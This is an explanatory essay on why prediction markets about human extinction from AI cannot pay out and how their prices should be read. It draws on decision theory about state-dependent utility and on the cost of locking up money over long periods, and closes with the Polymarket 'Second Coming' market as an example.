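# Prediction markets on human extinction from AI: why they cannot pay out, and how to read their prices

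## What a prediction market price is supposed to mean

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. Americans have bet on elections in organized markets since the 1880s, and traders now also bet on wars, epidemics, the weather and new technology. Journalists and forecasters usually quote the price as a probability. Polymarket, a large blockchain-based betting platform, tells new users under the heading "Prices Are Probabilities" that a price of 65 cents for a contract that pays $1 means a chance of about 65%.

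In some of these markets, people bet on whether artificial intelligence (AI) will wipe out humanity. Below, "doom" means human extinction caused by AI before the date in the market's question. A price on doom looks just like a price on an election. Whether we should read it the same way depends on why people read election prices as probabilities.

### The contract

Suppose a candidate is running for president and traders can buy two kinds of share. A YES share pays $1 if she wins, and a NO share pays $1 if she loses. If one person buys YES for 60 cents and another buys NO for 40 cents, together they have put up the dollar that one of them will collect.

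| Share | Buyer pays | Collects if she wins | Collects if she loses | Gain or loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YES | $0.60 | $1.00 | $0 | +$0.40 if she wins, −$0.60 if she loses |
| NO | $0.40 | $0 | $1.00 | −$0.40 if she wins, +$0.60 if she loses |

The YES and NO prices add up to about a dollar because traders would profit from any gap. Polymarket's *Positions & Tokens* explains that anyone can lock up $1 to receive one YES and one NO share, or return a pair to get $1 back. If a pair cost 95 cents, traders would buy pairs and redeem them until the discount disappeared. One price is therefore enough to describe the market, by convention the YES price, written *q* from here on.

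Both stakes stay locked until the election result is known. The traders are strangers, and the simplest way to make sure the loser pays is to hold the money in advance. Polymarket Exchange's *Collateral and Margin* describes the same bet, treating the NO side as a seller of YES. The seller receives 60 cents from the buyer and posts a full dollar, so 40 cents of it is the seller's own money. The exchange continues to hold the full dollar even if the price later moves in the seller's favor. In return, neither side is ever asked for more money.

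A trader can sell to someone else before the vote. Someone who buys YES at 40 cents and sells at 70 makes 30 cents.

### From belief to price

Take a trader who thinks the candidate has a 70% chance, and write *p* for that belief. If she buys YES at 60 cents, she expects to gain 40 cents with probability 0.7 and to lose 60 cents with probability 0.3:

0.7 × 0.40 − 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.10

That is ten cents a share on average. In general, a trader with belief *p* facing a price *q* has an expected gain of *p*(1 − *q*) − (1 − *p*)*q*, or *p* − *q*, on a YES share and *q* − *p* on a NO share. So the trader should buy YES if their belief is above the price and NO if it is below. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (2022) gives the example of a person who believes 70% and should therefore buy at any price under 70 cents.

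Her buying raises the price. She buys the shares offered at 60 cents, then those at 61, then 62, and stops at 70, where her expected gain is zero. People who think the event is less likely push the price down. The price settles where the demand for YES shares equals the demand for NO shares.

It is less clear what an outsider can infer from the price at which trading settles. Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, objected that researchers were calling prices "market probabilities" without a formal argument, and built a model in which the phrase is wrong. His traders care only about their average winnings, and each stakes a fixed budget in full. At a price of 60 cents, a dollar buys 1.67 YES shares or 2.5 NO shares, so the two sides match only if 60% of the money is on YES. An outsider can then infer only that 60% of traders put the probability of YES above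 60%. The average of all traders' beliefs could be anywhere between 36% and 84%.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, answered with traders who are more careful with their money. In their first model a trader values each doubling of wealth equally (economists call this log utility), and buys this many YES shares:

wealth × (*p* − *q*) / (*q*(1 − *q*))

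A trader with $1,000 and a belief of 70% would then buy 417 shares at 60 cents, 220 at 65 cents and none at 70 cents. Demand rises linearly with belief, so purchases and sales balance only when the price equals the traders' average belief, weighted by wealth. If a trader with $3,000 believes 70% and a trader with $1,000 believes 50%, the price is 65 cents.

Other attitudes to risk move the price away from the average belief, though usually by only about a percentage point when traders do not disagree too widely. Wolfers and Zitzewitz also tested the idea on the 2004 US election. On the eve of the vote, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents, while polls found that 62% of the public thought Bush was more likely to win. They fitted a range of models to those two figures, and the average belief was between 54% and 59% in all of them.

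For a contract near even odds, this seems a good enough answer to Manski. It is weaker at prices near zero, where Wolfers and Zitzewitz advise more caution. At a price of 5 cents, Manski's limits for the average belief are 0.25% and 9.75%. That range is narrow in percentage points, but its upper limit is 39 times its lower limit, and for a catastrophe the ratio may matter more than the difference.

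Even if the price matches what traders believe, they could all be wrong. Their record on elections is good. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, compared forecasters of the 2024 US elections by Brier score, which is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome (lower is better). In the national presidential race, the four market-based forecasters without a tight limit on stakes scored between 0.166 and 0.185, and three poll-based models scored between 0.241 and 0.252. That race is only one event, and anyone who leaned further toward Donald Trump would have scored better on it. But the New York betting markets also picked the winner of nearly every presidential election from 1884 to 1940.

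Crane and Strumpf attribute the market's accuracy to the money traded on it. On Kalshi, an exchange under US federal regulation, traders with more than 100 trades each accounted for 93% of the volume, and the direction of their bets was unrelated to the politics of the places where they lived. Markets with less money did worse. PredictIt, which capped each trader at $850 per contract, scored 0.219 on the presidency, and a poll-based model beat Kalshi in 24 House races where the exchange had drawn under $250,000 in total.

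Outside elections, the evidence is patchier. Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* (2026) reports that Polymarket traders put the chance of 2026 becoming the hottest year on record at 34%, close to climate scientist Zeke Hausfather's estimate of 28%. But after a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship, traders put the chance that a hantavirus pandemic would be declared at 19%, and the price fell to 5% within the month. An infectious-disease researcher in the same article called the chance of a global outbreak "very, very low".

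### What has to be true for the argument to work

The whole argument depends on the calculation *p* − *q*, which leaves out several things that hardly anyone would think to mention for an election.

A trader who pays 60 cents for a share that pays $1 if a candidate wins stands to gain 40 cents. The trader makes that gain only if the exchange has the dollar, somebody announces the result, and the trader is still around to collect the money.

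It also weighs 40 cents gained in one future against 60 cents lost in another as if a cent were worth the same in both. Wolfers and Zitzewitz state this condition in their model: "Wealth is only affected by the event via the prediction market". The condition fails for a member of the candidate's staff who will be out of work if she loses, because a dollar will be worth more to him after a defeat than after a victory. He might pay 45 cents for a NO share as insurance, even though he believes the chance of defeat is 40%, and his purchase pushes the price away from his belief. One such person makes no difference to a big market, but if the event changes the value of money for every trader, nobody is left to correct the price.

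Finally, the calculation is only right if a dollar at settlement is worth the same as a dollar today. This was nearly true for Kalshi's election traders in 2024, since the contracts opened on October 4 and the vote was on November 5. Over longer periods, a trader gives up whatever the money could have earned elsewhere. Polymarket partly offsets this loss by paying a holding reward of 4% a year on positions in some of its markets, but it can change the rate at any time.

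### Real money, play money and points

Polymarket and Kalshi are real-money exchanges. Traders stake dollars, or digital tokens with dollars behind them, and can withdraw what they win.

Manifold works in much the same way, with YES and NO shares and a moving price, but its main currency is mana, a play money that Manifold says users cannot cash out. Users can win a bigger balance and the standing that goes with it, which is a decent incentive on ordinary questions. Manifold reports that its forecasts fall on average within 4 percentage points of the true probability, and earlier work cited by Wolfers and Zitzewitz found play-money and real-money markets about equally good at predicting American football.

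Metaculus is a forecasting site where nobody trades. Each user states a probability, the site combines the answers, and users earn points for accuracy. Under a good points rule, users maximize their expected score by stating the probability they believe. Wolfers and Zitzewitz describe a football contest that awarded 100 − 400(*w* − *s*)² points, where *s* is the probability a player states and *w* is 1 if the team wins and 0 if it loses. A player who believes the probability is 70% can expect 16 points for stating 70%, 12 for stating 60% or 80%, and −20 for stating 100%. In the contest's 2003 season, two mock entries that copied market prices, one from a real-money exchange and one from a play-money exchange, finished seventh and ninth out of almost 2,000.

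Traders on Manifold can bet mana on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2100. James Dillard's *Manifold Creator* page lists the market as having 814 traders. Metaculus users have posted two related questions: lbiii's *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?* (2024) and jzima's *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (2017), which covers extinction from any cause.

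### The same contract on extinction

Suppose the market is about human extinction from AI instead of an election, and a YES share costs 10 cents. If humanity survives past the deadline, the share pays nothing and the buyer loses 10 cents. If humanity goes extinct, the YES share wins, but the buyer and everyone at the exchange are dead, so no one can pay or collect. Anyone who buys YES and holds it until the deadline therefore loses money in every outcome they survive, even if they firmly believe the risk is high and are right about it.

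Polymarket's blockchain software releases winnings after someone proposes a result and posts a bond, and the result survives a challenge period. A program could perhaps do all of this after extinction, so the winner's account would receive the dollar on time, but nobody would be alive to spend it. Extinction therefore breaks two separate assumptions, that winners get paid and that money keeps its value whether or not the event happens. Automatic payment would fix only the first. A NO buyer who turns out to be wrong likewise loses 90 cents when nobody is alive to be worse off, so *p* − *q* no longer describes what either side stands to gain.

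Mana has the same defect as dollars. Scrooge McDuck, who creates Manifold markets on AI disasters, writes in *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* that YES holders "can't win mana without being dead" and thinks the prices behave more like opinion polls. A commenter on Kendiukhov's *AI doom markets*, a list of such questions, used a similar description, "mana-weighted polls".

Scoring forecasts with points instead of money has the same problem. Under the football contest's rule, a living person could only ever score 100 − 400*s*² on an extinction question, so they would maximize their score by answering zero, whether they believe 1% or 60%. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* quotes a half-joking comment that recommends this strategy, giving the lowest possible probability, for a Metaculus question on extinction by 2100. A good record on other questions offers little reassurance either, because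 no forecaster will ever have a correct prediction of human extinction to show.

Waiting for the payout is a milder problem, because a NO share on doom eventually pays a living person, who may also be able to sell it sooner. But Kalshi's election traders in 2024 waited about a month at most, while the Metaculus questions above do not close until January 2100. Scrooge McDuck notes that even people confident of survival have little reason to buy NO on such terms, since they can get a better yearly return elsewhere.

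## Working out what each side can collect

Suppose again that a YES share on human extinction costs 10 cents and a NO share costs 90 cents. For now, this example ignores the cost of tying up money until the deadline and assumes that a trader who does not bet keeps the cash. There are four possible results.

| Share | Buyer pays | If humanity goes extinct | If humanity survives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
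| YES | $0.10 | Gains $0.90, with nobody left to spend it | Loses $0.10 |
| NO | $0.90 | Loses $0.90, with nobody left to miss it | Gains $0.10 |

Only the survival column matters to a trader, and its figures don't depend on how likely the trader thinks extinction is. Someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 90% should therefore both buy NO.

Even at 3 cents, the YES buyer loses 3 cents in the only outcome where anyone can collect, and the NO buyer gains 3 cents, so no price above zero is stable.

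All this assumes that money is worth nothing after the event. Some traders may disagree, and many questions about catastrophes cover events that some people would survive. It is useful to have a rule that works for any value of money after the event, with extinction as a special case.

### The general rule

Let *m* be the value to a trader of an extra dollar if the event happens, relative to its value if the event does not happen. *m* is 1 for most people betting on an election and 0 for extinction. It can also be above 1. The campaign worker who pays 45 cents for insurance against a defeat he considers 40% likely must value money at least 1.23 times as much after a defeat as after a victory.

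Now take a trader with belief *p* who pays *q* for a YES share instead of holding cash. If the event happens, she has 1 − *q* more than she would have had, and each of those dollars is worth *m* to her. If it does not happen, she has *q* less, at full value. Her expected gain is

*p* × *m* × (1 − *q*) − (1 − *p*) × *q*

She is indifferent when this equals zero, which happens when

*q* / (1 − *q*) = *m* × *p* / (1 − *p*)

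The left side is the price expressed as odds. The right side is *m* times the odds she believes. Solving for the price gives

*q* = *pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *p*)

She should buy YES below this price and NO above it. The cutoff is the same for both shares because a YES buyer gains and a NO buyer loses in the outcome where money is worth *m*. If *m* is 1, the formula reduces to *q* = *p*, the usual rule for election markets.

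| Belief in the event | Break-even price, *m* = 1 | Break-even price, *m* = 0.1 | Break-even price, *m* = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 20% | 20% | 2.4% | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 9.1% | 0 |

When a trader thinks the event is unlikely, the most she would pay is close to *m* times her probability. The discount is smaller at higher probabilities, and a trader who is 99% sure of the event and has an *m* of 0.1 would pay up to 91 cents. If *m* is exactly zero, she would pay nothing even at 99%. If she is also completely certain of extinction, the formula gives zero divided by zero, because she has no use for money in any outcome she expects and all prices are the same to her.

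Someone looking at a price has to run the formula backwards:

*p* = *q* / (*q* + *m*(1 − *q*))

Suppose a trader is indifferent at 5 cents. Her belief is 5% if *m* is 1, about 10% if *m* is 0.5, 34% if *m* is 0.1, and 84% if *m* is 0.01. An observer who does not know *m* therefore learns very little about her belief from that price. If *m* is zero, she would pay 5 cents only if she were certain of the event, so anyone with ordinary doubts who pays it must have some other reason.

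The formula applies to small bets, where the last dollar won is worth as much to her as the first. For large bets, her attitude to risk also matters.

### An old problem in probability theory

The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti argued in 1937 that we can learn how probable a person thinks an event is from the terms on which they would bet on it. In 1954, the American statistician Leonard Savage turned this idea into a full theory of choice. He listed conditions that a person's choices should meet, and showed that if they do, one set of probabilities and one scale of value for the prizes can explain those choices.

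Savage's result gives a unique set of probabilities only if we assume that a prize is worth the same to the person however the world turns out. Economists call each way the world could turn out a "state", and they say that someone for whom a prize's worth varies between states has "state-dependent utility". Mongin's *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* gives as the standard example a person choosing between options when they live in some states and die in others.

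The game theorist Robert Aumann raised the problem in a letter to Leonard Savage dated 8 January 1971. Jacques Drèze published the letter in a 1987 book. Aumann's example was a man betting on whether his wife will survive an operation. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, works through the case in detail. In his version, Mr. Smith is a surgeon who knows the procedure, which will either kill his wife or cure her. She wants his opinion before deciding whether to have it, so she asks a decision theorist to find out what he believes by offering him bets.

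Suppose Mr. Smith's wife is considering an operation, and he thinks she has a 50% chance of dying from it. If she dies, he will be so devastated that no amount of money will matter to him. He will therefore pay nothing for a share that pays out if she dies, and bet all he can on her survival. A decision theorist would conclude from these bets that he considers the operation perfectly safe, and his wife might go ahead with it for that reason.

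In another variation, her death would leave Mr. Smith downhearted instead of devastated. He would carry on, but enjoy each dollar half as much. With *p* at 50% and *m* at 0.5, his break-even price for the share on her death is 33 cents, so he bets like a man who would be unaffected by her death and believes the risk is one in three.

The decision theorist could not detect the mistake from the bets of the devastated husband or the downhearted husband, because Baccelli shows that both men meet all of Savage's conditions. Baccelli also describes a husband who would become more cautious after his wife's death and would then value a prize at the square root of its size. If he is offered a choice between two bets, one pays $100 if his wife dies, and the other pays $100 if some one-in-ten event happens that is only possible if she lives. He values the first bet at 0.5 × 10 = 5 and the second at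 0.1 × 100 = 10, so he takes the second. If the prize is $9, the values are 1.5 and 0.9, so he takes the first. He seems to think his wife's death is less likely than the other event when the prize is large and more likely when it is small, so an observer can tell that something is wrong.

This inconsistency does not arise when money is worthless after the event. Baccelli calls an event cognitively null if a person thinks it cannot happen, and conatively null if no payoff would matter to the person after it. People bet the same way on both kinds of event. A price of zero on doom could therefore come from traders who are sure that humanity will survive, or from terrified traders who realize they would never collect.

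Savage accepted the objection. He replied that the problem was "serious" but that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along" (quoted in Tsakas, 2022, *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*).

Tsakas points out that people often want an expert's belief for use in their own decisions, as when an investor asks a property expert about future house prices. They then need to separate the expert's belief from the expert's values. Mrs. Smith is in this position, and so is anyone who looks at a doom market to learn about the risk of doom. Some theorists have thought the distinction hardly matters, because if two combinations of belief and value lead to the same bets, either will predict what the person chooses next. That is reasonable if the aim is to predict choices.

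Baccelli (2019) gives the general algebra in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*. A person who believes an event has a two-thirds chance, and who would value money half as much if it happened, makes the same bets as someone who believes the chance is one-half and values money equally either way. More generally, bets that fit one probability above zero also fit any other probability between zero and one, provided we adjust the value of money to match. The bets determine only the product of belief and value, so further bets on the same event cannot separate the two.

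He also borrows an example that makes the problem look less psychological. Suppose a euro will be worth $2 if a certain party wins an election and $1 if it loses. A trader whose dollar bets imply a 50% chance of a win will bet in euros as if the chance were two-thirds, even though her opinion of the party's chances hasn't changed. We can't call either number her belief until we decide which currency has the steady value.

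### Separating the belief from the value of money

Researchers who interview experts about risks run into this problem too. Kadane and Winkler studied three ways of getting a probability from an expert in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (1988). In the lottery method, the expert compares a prize that depends on the event with the same prize at a known chance, and the interviewer adjusts the chance until the expert has no preference. A scoring rule rewards the expert for accuracy, as the football contest did with points. A promissory note pays a fixed sum if the event happens, much like a YES share, and the expert names a price for it.

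All three methods give the right answer if every extra dollar is worth the same to the expert. Otherwise, the lottery method still works if the expert has nothing else riding on the event, which Kadane and Winkler call the no-stakes condition. The other two need that condition and very small payments. When the expert does have other stakes, all three can give a wrong number, and Kadane and Winkler found particularly extreme errors in an example with a market in equilibrium.

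Everyone has a stake in human extinction, so no trader on a doom market meets the no-stakes condition. Making the bets smaller does not help either. Small payments reduce the effect of ordinary risk aversion because a person values the first dollar of a small prize about as much as the last. But *m* is the value of a dollar in one outcome relative to its value in another, and after extinction no amount of money has any value.

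Tsakas proposes a way around the problem for events less final than extinction. His example is a woman whose husband is paralyzed. She thinks he has a 10% chance of recovering, but she would get more out of money if he did, so her bets on his recovery don't reliably show what she believes. Suppose the husband is in a drug trial, where he had a 50% chance of receiving the drug rather than a placebo. The researcher asks her to make two bets on which one he received. The first counts only if he recovers, and the second only if he does not. Within each bet, money has the same value to her whether she wins or loses, so her odds reflect her beliefs.

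The researcher can then work back to the wife's estimate of her husband's chance of recovering on the placebo. Suppose she believes that chance is 10% and that the drug would raise it to 30%. She will then put the probability that he had the placebo at 25% if he recovers and 56.25% if he does not. The average of these two figures, weighted by his chances of recovering and not recovering, must equal the known 50%, so his overall chance of recovery must be 20%. His chance of recovering on the placebo is therefore 0.25 × 0.20 / 0.50, or 10%.

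The method fails for extinction because one of the two bets would count only if everyone were dead. A trader does not care how such a bet turns out, so the researcher learns nothing from her choice and cannot solve for the answer from the other bet alone. In the later paper, Baccelli also notes that the solutions he examines make little progress with events after which payoffs do not matter.

The remaining methods don't rely on bets. Drèze and Rustichini's survey discusses asking people about hypothetical choices, and learning from the effort people make when they can influence the outcome. Mongin describes a version of the hypothetical approach in which the researcher asks what a person would choose if they held some stated probability, then uses the answers to work out how much they value money in each outcome. But he doubts that people can always make sense of choosing with beliefs they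 don't hold. Researchers could also ask traders directly for their probability of doom. That avoids *m*, but traders would then have no money at stake to encourage a careful answer.

### Investors and the end of the world

Wall Street traders noticed the same problem on their own. Art Cashin, later UBS's director of floor operations at the New York Stock Exchange, was a young trader during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. In the version of his story in MoneyWeek's *Pricing Armageddon*, he wanted to sell stocks, and an older colleague told him to buy if he heard that missiles were flying: "if you're wrong, the trade will never clear. We'll all be dead."

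Clearing a trade means completing the exchange of money and shares. Selling short means selling borrowed stocks in the hope of buying them back more cheaply, and for Cashin it was the equivalent of buying a YES share on doom. His colleague told him to take the NO side. The advice holds however likely the missiles are, because a seller who turns out to be right gains nothing.

Benzinga's *Art Cashin's Lessons* gives a slightly different account, which the investment manager Barry Ritholtz heard from Cashin over dinner. Cashin heard a rumor that missiles would strike in 11 minutes and ran around the trading floor trying to sell short. His boss later told him that he should have bought, because the world never ends, and if it did, "who are you going to settle the trade with?" The first argument, that the world never ends, is about *p*, and a trader with good evidence of a launch could reasonably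 reject it. The second, that nobody would be left to settle the trade, is about *m*, and it would hold even if the trader knew the missiles were coming.

Peter Berezin, chief global strategist at the investment research firm BCA Research, gave similar advice after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. In *Rising Risk Of A Nuclear Apocalypse*, he put the chance of a civilization-ending nuclear war over the next 12 months at 10%, and still recommended that investors stay in stocks. A nuclear war might make stocks worthless, but everything else an investor could own would then be worthless too.

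Suppose a $100 investment in stocks will be worth $108 in a year if there is no nuclear war and nothing if there is. Cash would also be worthless after a war, so an investor should compare $108 with $100 and buy the stocks, whether they think the chance of war is 10% or 50%. At a 10% chance, the stocks are worth $97.20 on average, but comparing that with $100 in cash ignores that the cash would lose its value in a war too.

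The economist Willem Buiter, replying to Berezin in Project Syndicate, agreed that nobody can hedge against an apocalypse and that it makes sense to own whatever will rise if there isn't one. But he objected that this doesn't help investors unless they know which assets will rise. He suggested that stocks might already be too expensive and that the market could be in an "apocalypse-denial bubble".

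Buiter's objection is a good one against buying stocks, but it is much weaker against buying NO on doom. The $108 in the example above is only my guess about what stocks will be worth in a peaceful year, and it could be wrong. A NO share bought at 90 cents pays exactly $1 if humanity survives, so to profit, its buyer needs to know nothing about the economy except what a dollar will buy.

### When money keeps some of its value

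Each step from the payoff table to a price of zero depends on *m* being zero, but for several reasons it might not be.

The most familiar is that people care what happens to their money after they die. People buy life insurance, which is a bet on their own death, because their families will need the money. *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities* (Karni and Schmeidler, 1991) uses life insurance as its example of state-dependent utility, and in its model extra wealth is still worth having after the owner dies. For a parent with young children, *m* could easily be above 1. Human extinction kills the heirs as well as the trader, so *m* goes back to zero.

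Catastrophes that leave survivors are harder to judge, because *m* could rise or fall. After a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity but left banks and shops working, many survivors would be poorer and would value an extra dollar more than before. If *m* were 2, a trader who believed the chance was 20% would pay up to 33 cents. After a disaster that destroyed the currency, *m* might be 0.1 for the same trader, who would then pay only up to 2.4 cents. MoneyWeek suggests that physical gold would be about the only useful asset after a devastating but survivable nuclear war. A contract that paid in gold might then have a much higher *m* than one that paid in dollars, if anyone could still deliver the gold.

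Many questions cover both kinds of outcome. The Metaculus question on whether AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 covers a world with 4,000 survivors as well as a world with none. For these questions, *m* is an average over the ways the event could happen, weighted by their probabilities. If a trader thinks the event, should it happen, has a 90% chance of being complete extinction, and that money would otherwise keep its full value, her *m* is 0.1. Full value is a very generous assumption, because a few thousand survivors would have little use for a balance on a trading site.

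A trader who barely minds losing her stake still has a break-even price of zero, because she takes a loss, however small, in every outcome she survives. The same is true of a trader who wants to be proved right. A trader who plans to give her winnings to charity needs living people to spend the donation. None of these motives raises *m* for extinction, although a plan to help survivors could raise it a lot for a lesser catastrophe.

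A reward that comes at the time of the trade works differently. Suppose a trader values putting her honest opinion on record at 2 cents a share. If *m* is zero and she believes the chance of doom is 20%, she expects to lose 0.8 × *q* on each share, so she will pay up to 2.5 cents. At a belief of 1% she would pay up to 2.02 cents, and at 50% up to 4 cents. Her belief has a small effect on the price she will pay, but the value she puts on recording her opinion affects it much more.

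Finally, people might see extinction coming and spend their money while there was still something to buy, in which case *m* would be above zero. But a warning period helps a YES holder only if she is paid during it. Otherwise she is worse off than if she had kept her cash, which she could have spent in those last weeks. Suppose she believes that, if extinction comes, she has a one-in-four chance of collecting the full dollar in time to enjoy it as much as usual, and that otherwise money will be worthless to her. Her *m* is then 0.25, and with a 20% belief in extinction she would pay up to 5.9 cents for a YES share.

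The trader could collect her dollar early if the exchange's rules allowed it to settle the question before anyone had died. Otherwise she would have to sell the share to another trader, who would face the same payoffs with less time left.

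## Adding the cost of money tied up for years

The payoff table in the previous section compares a NO share with cash that sits idle until the deadline. On that comparison, a trader for whom money is worthless after extinction (*m* = 0) should always buy NO. But few people leave money idle for years. If a NO share costs 90 cents and pays $1 in ten years, its buyer earns about 1.1% a year, and a savings account could easily pay more.

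### Comparing NO with savings

Suppose a trader can earn a yearly return *r* elsewhere, and the deadline is *T* years away. A NO share costs 1 − *q*. If she saves that money instead, she will have (1 − *q*)(1 + *r*)^*T* at the deadline. If humanity survives, the NO share pays 1, so she should buy it only if 1 is more than her savings would have grown to. Rearranged, the condition is

*q* > 1 − 1 / (1 + *r*)^*T*

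Her belief *p* no longer affects her choice. If humanity goes extinct, she loses her stake in NO, but her savings would have been worthless too. She therefore only needs to compare how much money each choice would give her if humanity survives.

The 90-cent share fails this test because 90 cents invested at 4% a year grows to $1.33 in ten years, while the share pays at most $1. To beat a 4% return, NO would have to cost less than 67.6 cents, which means a YES price above 32.4 cents.

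A return of 4% is roughly what a US Treasury bill, a short-term loan to the US government, would pay, as Parry (2026) notes in *Why is "Will Jesus Christ return" a Polymarket bet?* Stocks have returned more, about 7% a year on average, according to Economist Writing Every Day's *Long-Run Prediction Markets Just Got More Accurate*.

| Time to deadline | Lowest YES price at which NO beats 4% savings | Lowest YES price at which NO beats a 7% return |
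| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 3.8% | 6.5% |
| 4 years | 14.5% | 23.7% |
| 10 years | 32.4% | 49.2% |
| 74 years (end of 2100) | 94.5% | 99.3% |

For this trader, the 4% column is probably fairer. A NO share on doom pays $1 in every outcome she cares about, so it is as safe as the exchange that issues it, and she should compare it with other safe investments. But if all her savings are in stocks and she can't borrow cheaply, she has to sell stocks to make the bet, so the 7% column is closer to what she gives up.

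The last row is for doom by the end of 2100. If YES cost 90 cents, a trader who was certain that humanity would survive could buy NO for 10 cents and collect $1 in 74 years. In savings at 4%, the same 10 cents would grow to $1.82 by then.

### The no-trade range

A trader with *m* = 0 won't pay anything for YES, and she won't buy NO until the YES price passes the threshold. Her no-trade range therefore runs from zero to the threshold, which is 3.8 cents with one year to go and a return of 4%.

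Even a YES price of 3 cents was unstable when the alternative was idle cash, but it can last when savings earn interest. In a savings account, the 97 cents that a NO share costs would grow to just under $1.01 in a year. That is more than the $1 the share pays out, so nobody with such an account has a reason to push the price down by buying NO.

A trader whose alternative is to save should therefore never bet on doom, and should bet against it only when the price of doom is high enough for a NO share to beat her savings. The slogan "always bet against doom" is wrong for her. Art Cashin's colleague avoided this problem when he advised buying stocks during the missile crisis, because stocks can earn a return while their owner waits, whereas a NO share pays a fixed dollar however long the wait.

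Traders in ordinary markets have a no-trade range too. To have a dollar at the deadline, a trader must save *D* = 1 / (1 + *r*)^*T* today. If her break-even price before any cost of waiting is *b*, she buys YES when its price is below *D* × *b* and NO when the YES price is above 1 − *D* × (1 − *b*). For someone who gives a candidate a 50% chance in an election a year away, the range with *r* at 4% runs from 48.1 to 51.9 cents. The range is 1 − *D* wide whatever she believes. In a doom market *b* is zero, so the whole range lies above her break-even price.

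The economists Lionel Page and Robert Clemen described a similar no-trade region in 2013. Traders in their model value later payoffs less than earlier ones, so anyone whose belief is close to the market price stays out (Maresca 2026, *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*).

The formula does not predict where in the range a doom price will settle. When *m* is zero, nobody buys YES for the payout, so the price is above zero only if some buyers have another motive. Those buyers can push the price up to the threshold before betting against them becomes profitable. The threshold is 32 cents in a ten-year market, and in a market that runs to 2100 there is hardly any limit.

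This assumes that the NO buyer holds the share until the deadline. If she sells earlier and the price has stayed at the threshold, she still earns 4% a year. The threshold falls from 32.4 cents with ten years left to 29.7 cents with nine, so her NO share rises from 67.6 to 70.3 cents, a gain of 4%. If she expects the YES price to fall faster than that, she can profit by buying NO even when YES is below the threshold. She would then be betting on what other traders will do, and could lose money even if humanity survives.

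### Saving or spending

She could also spend the money now, and has good reason to if she expects the world to end. Let *d* be how much she values an extra dollar to spend at the deadline, if humanity survives, relative to a dollar to spend today. The value of *d* depends on how patient she is and how well off she expects to be.

Buying NO means giving up 1 − *q* of spending today for a dollar that arrives with probability 1 − *p* and has weight *d*. She should buy only if

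*q* > 1 − (1 − *p*)*d*

Now the more likely she thinks doom is, the less willing she is to bet against it, as most people would expect in a betting market. With *d* at 0.68 for a deadline ten years away, she needs a YES price above 33 cents if she puts the chance of doom at 1%, above 46 cents at 20%, and above 66 cents at 50%.

She can therefore judge the same purchase by two tests, only one of which includes her belief. The tests agree if she has already adjusted how much she saves to reflect that belief.

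Suppose she has $100,000 to divide between spending today and spending in ten years, and savings earn 4% a year. She cares equally about spending at either time. Like the traders in Wolfers and Zitzewitz's first model, she values each doubling of her spending equally, so an extra dollar is worth less to her the more she is already spending. If she is sure that humanity will survive, she spends $50,000 now and saves $50,000, which grows to about $74,000. An extra dollar in ten years is then worth 50/74 of a dollar today, so *d* is 0.68.

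Then she reads something that convinces her the risk of doom is 20%. If she keeps saving the same amount, a dollar promised for the deadline is worth 0.8 × 0.68, or 54 cents, and she needs a YES price above 46 cents to buy NO. But she is then saving too much, and does better by spending $55,556 now and saving $44,444, which grows to about $65,800. This leaves her less to spend in ten years, so an extra dollar at that point matters more to her, and *d* rises to 0.84. A promised dollar is then worth 0.8 × 0.84, or 67.6 cents, and her threshold returns to 32.4 cents.

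In general, she shifts money between saving and spending until the last dollar saved is worth exactly as much as the last dollar spent:

(1 − *p*) × *d* × (1 + *r*)^*T* = 1

If this holds, (1 − *p*)*d* equals 1 / (1 + *r*)^*T*, and the spending test becomes the savings test. Her fear of doom leads her to spend $5,556 more today than she did before, but it doesn't change the price at which she would bet.

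The tests still differ for a person who can't adjust. Someone with no savings to cut, who wants to borrow against her future salary but can't, is stuck with a low *d*. Her threshold stays above the saver's, so she will buy NO only at an even higher YES price. She still has no reason to buy YES.

### Betting against the Second Coming

A contract on an event that almost no trader thinks will happen helps show how much lock-up adds to a real price. Polymarket ran such a market in 2025, "Will Jesus Christ return in 2025?", and followed it with another on whether he will return before 2027.

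Most traders in markets on the Second Coming think it has practically no chance of happening, so for them it is what Baccelli calls cognitively null. Human extinction is instead conatively null, because no payoff would matter afterwards. The break-even price is zero in both cases, so the no-trade range is the same. Even a sincere believer in the Second Coming has only a weak reason to buy YES, since it is hard to say what a dollar would be worth afterwards.

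People in the business jokingly call the contract the "Jesus bond", according to PBS's *What Prediction Markets Don't Want You to Know* (2026). A NO share works like a bond: the buyer gets it at a discount and redeems it for $1 at the end of the year. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) reports that NO cost about 96 cents for months in 2025. Traders put about $3.3 million on the market that year. Bloomberg's *Bet Against Christ's Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026) puts the annual return at 5.5%, but Gizmodo's *Checking in on Polymarket* notes that this figure applies to people who bought in April, when the YES price was near its peak.

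The 4% return on a Treasury bill allows a threshold for each date on which the price is known.

| Date | YES price | Time to deadline | Yearly return on NO | Threshold at 4% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spring 2025 | 4.0 cents | 9 months | 5.6% | 2.9 cents |
| Mid-2025 | 2.9 cents | 6 months | 6.1% | 1.9 cents |
| January 2026 | 2.5 cents | 12 months | 2.6% | 3.8 cents |
| 10 February 2026 | 4.7 cents | 10½ months | 5.6% | 3.4 cents |

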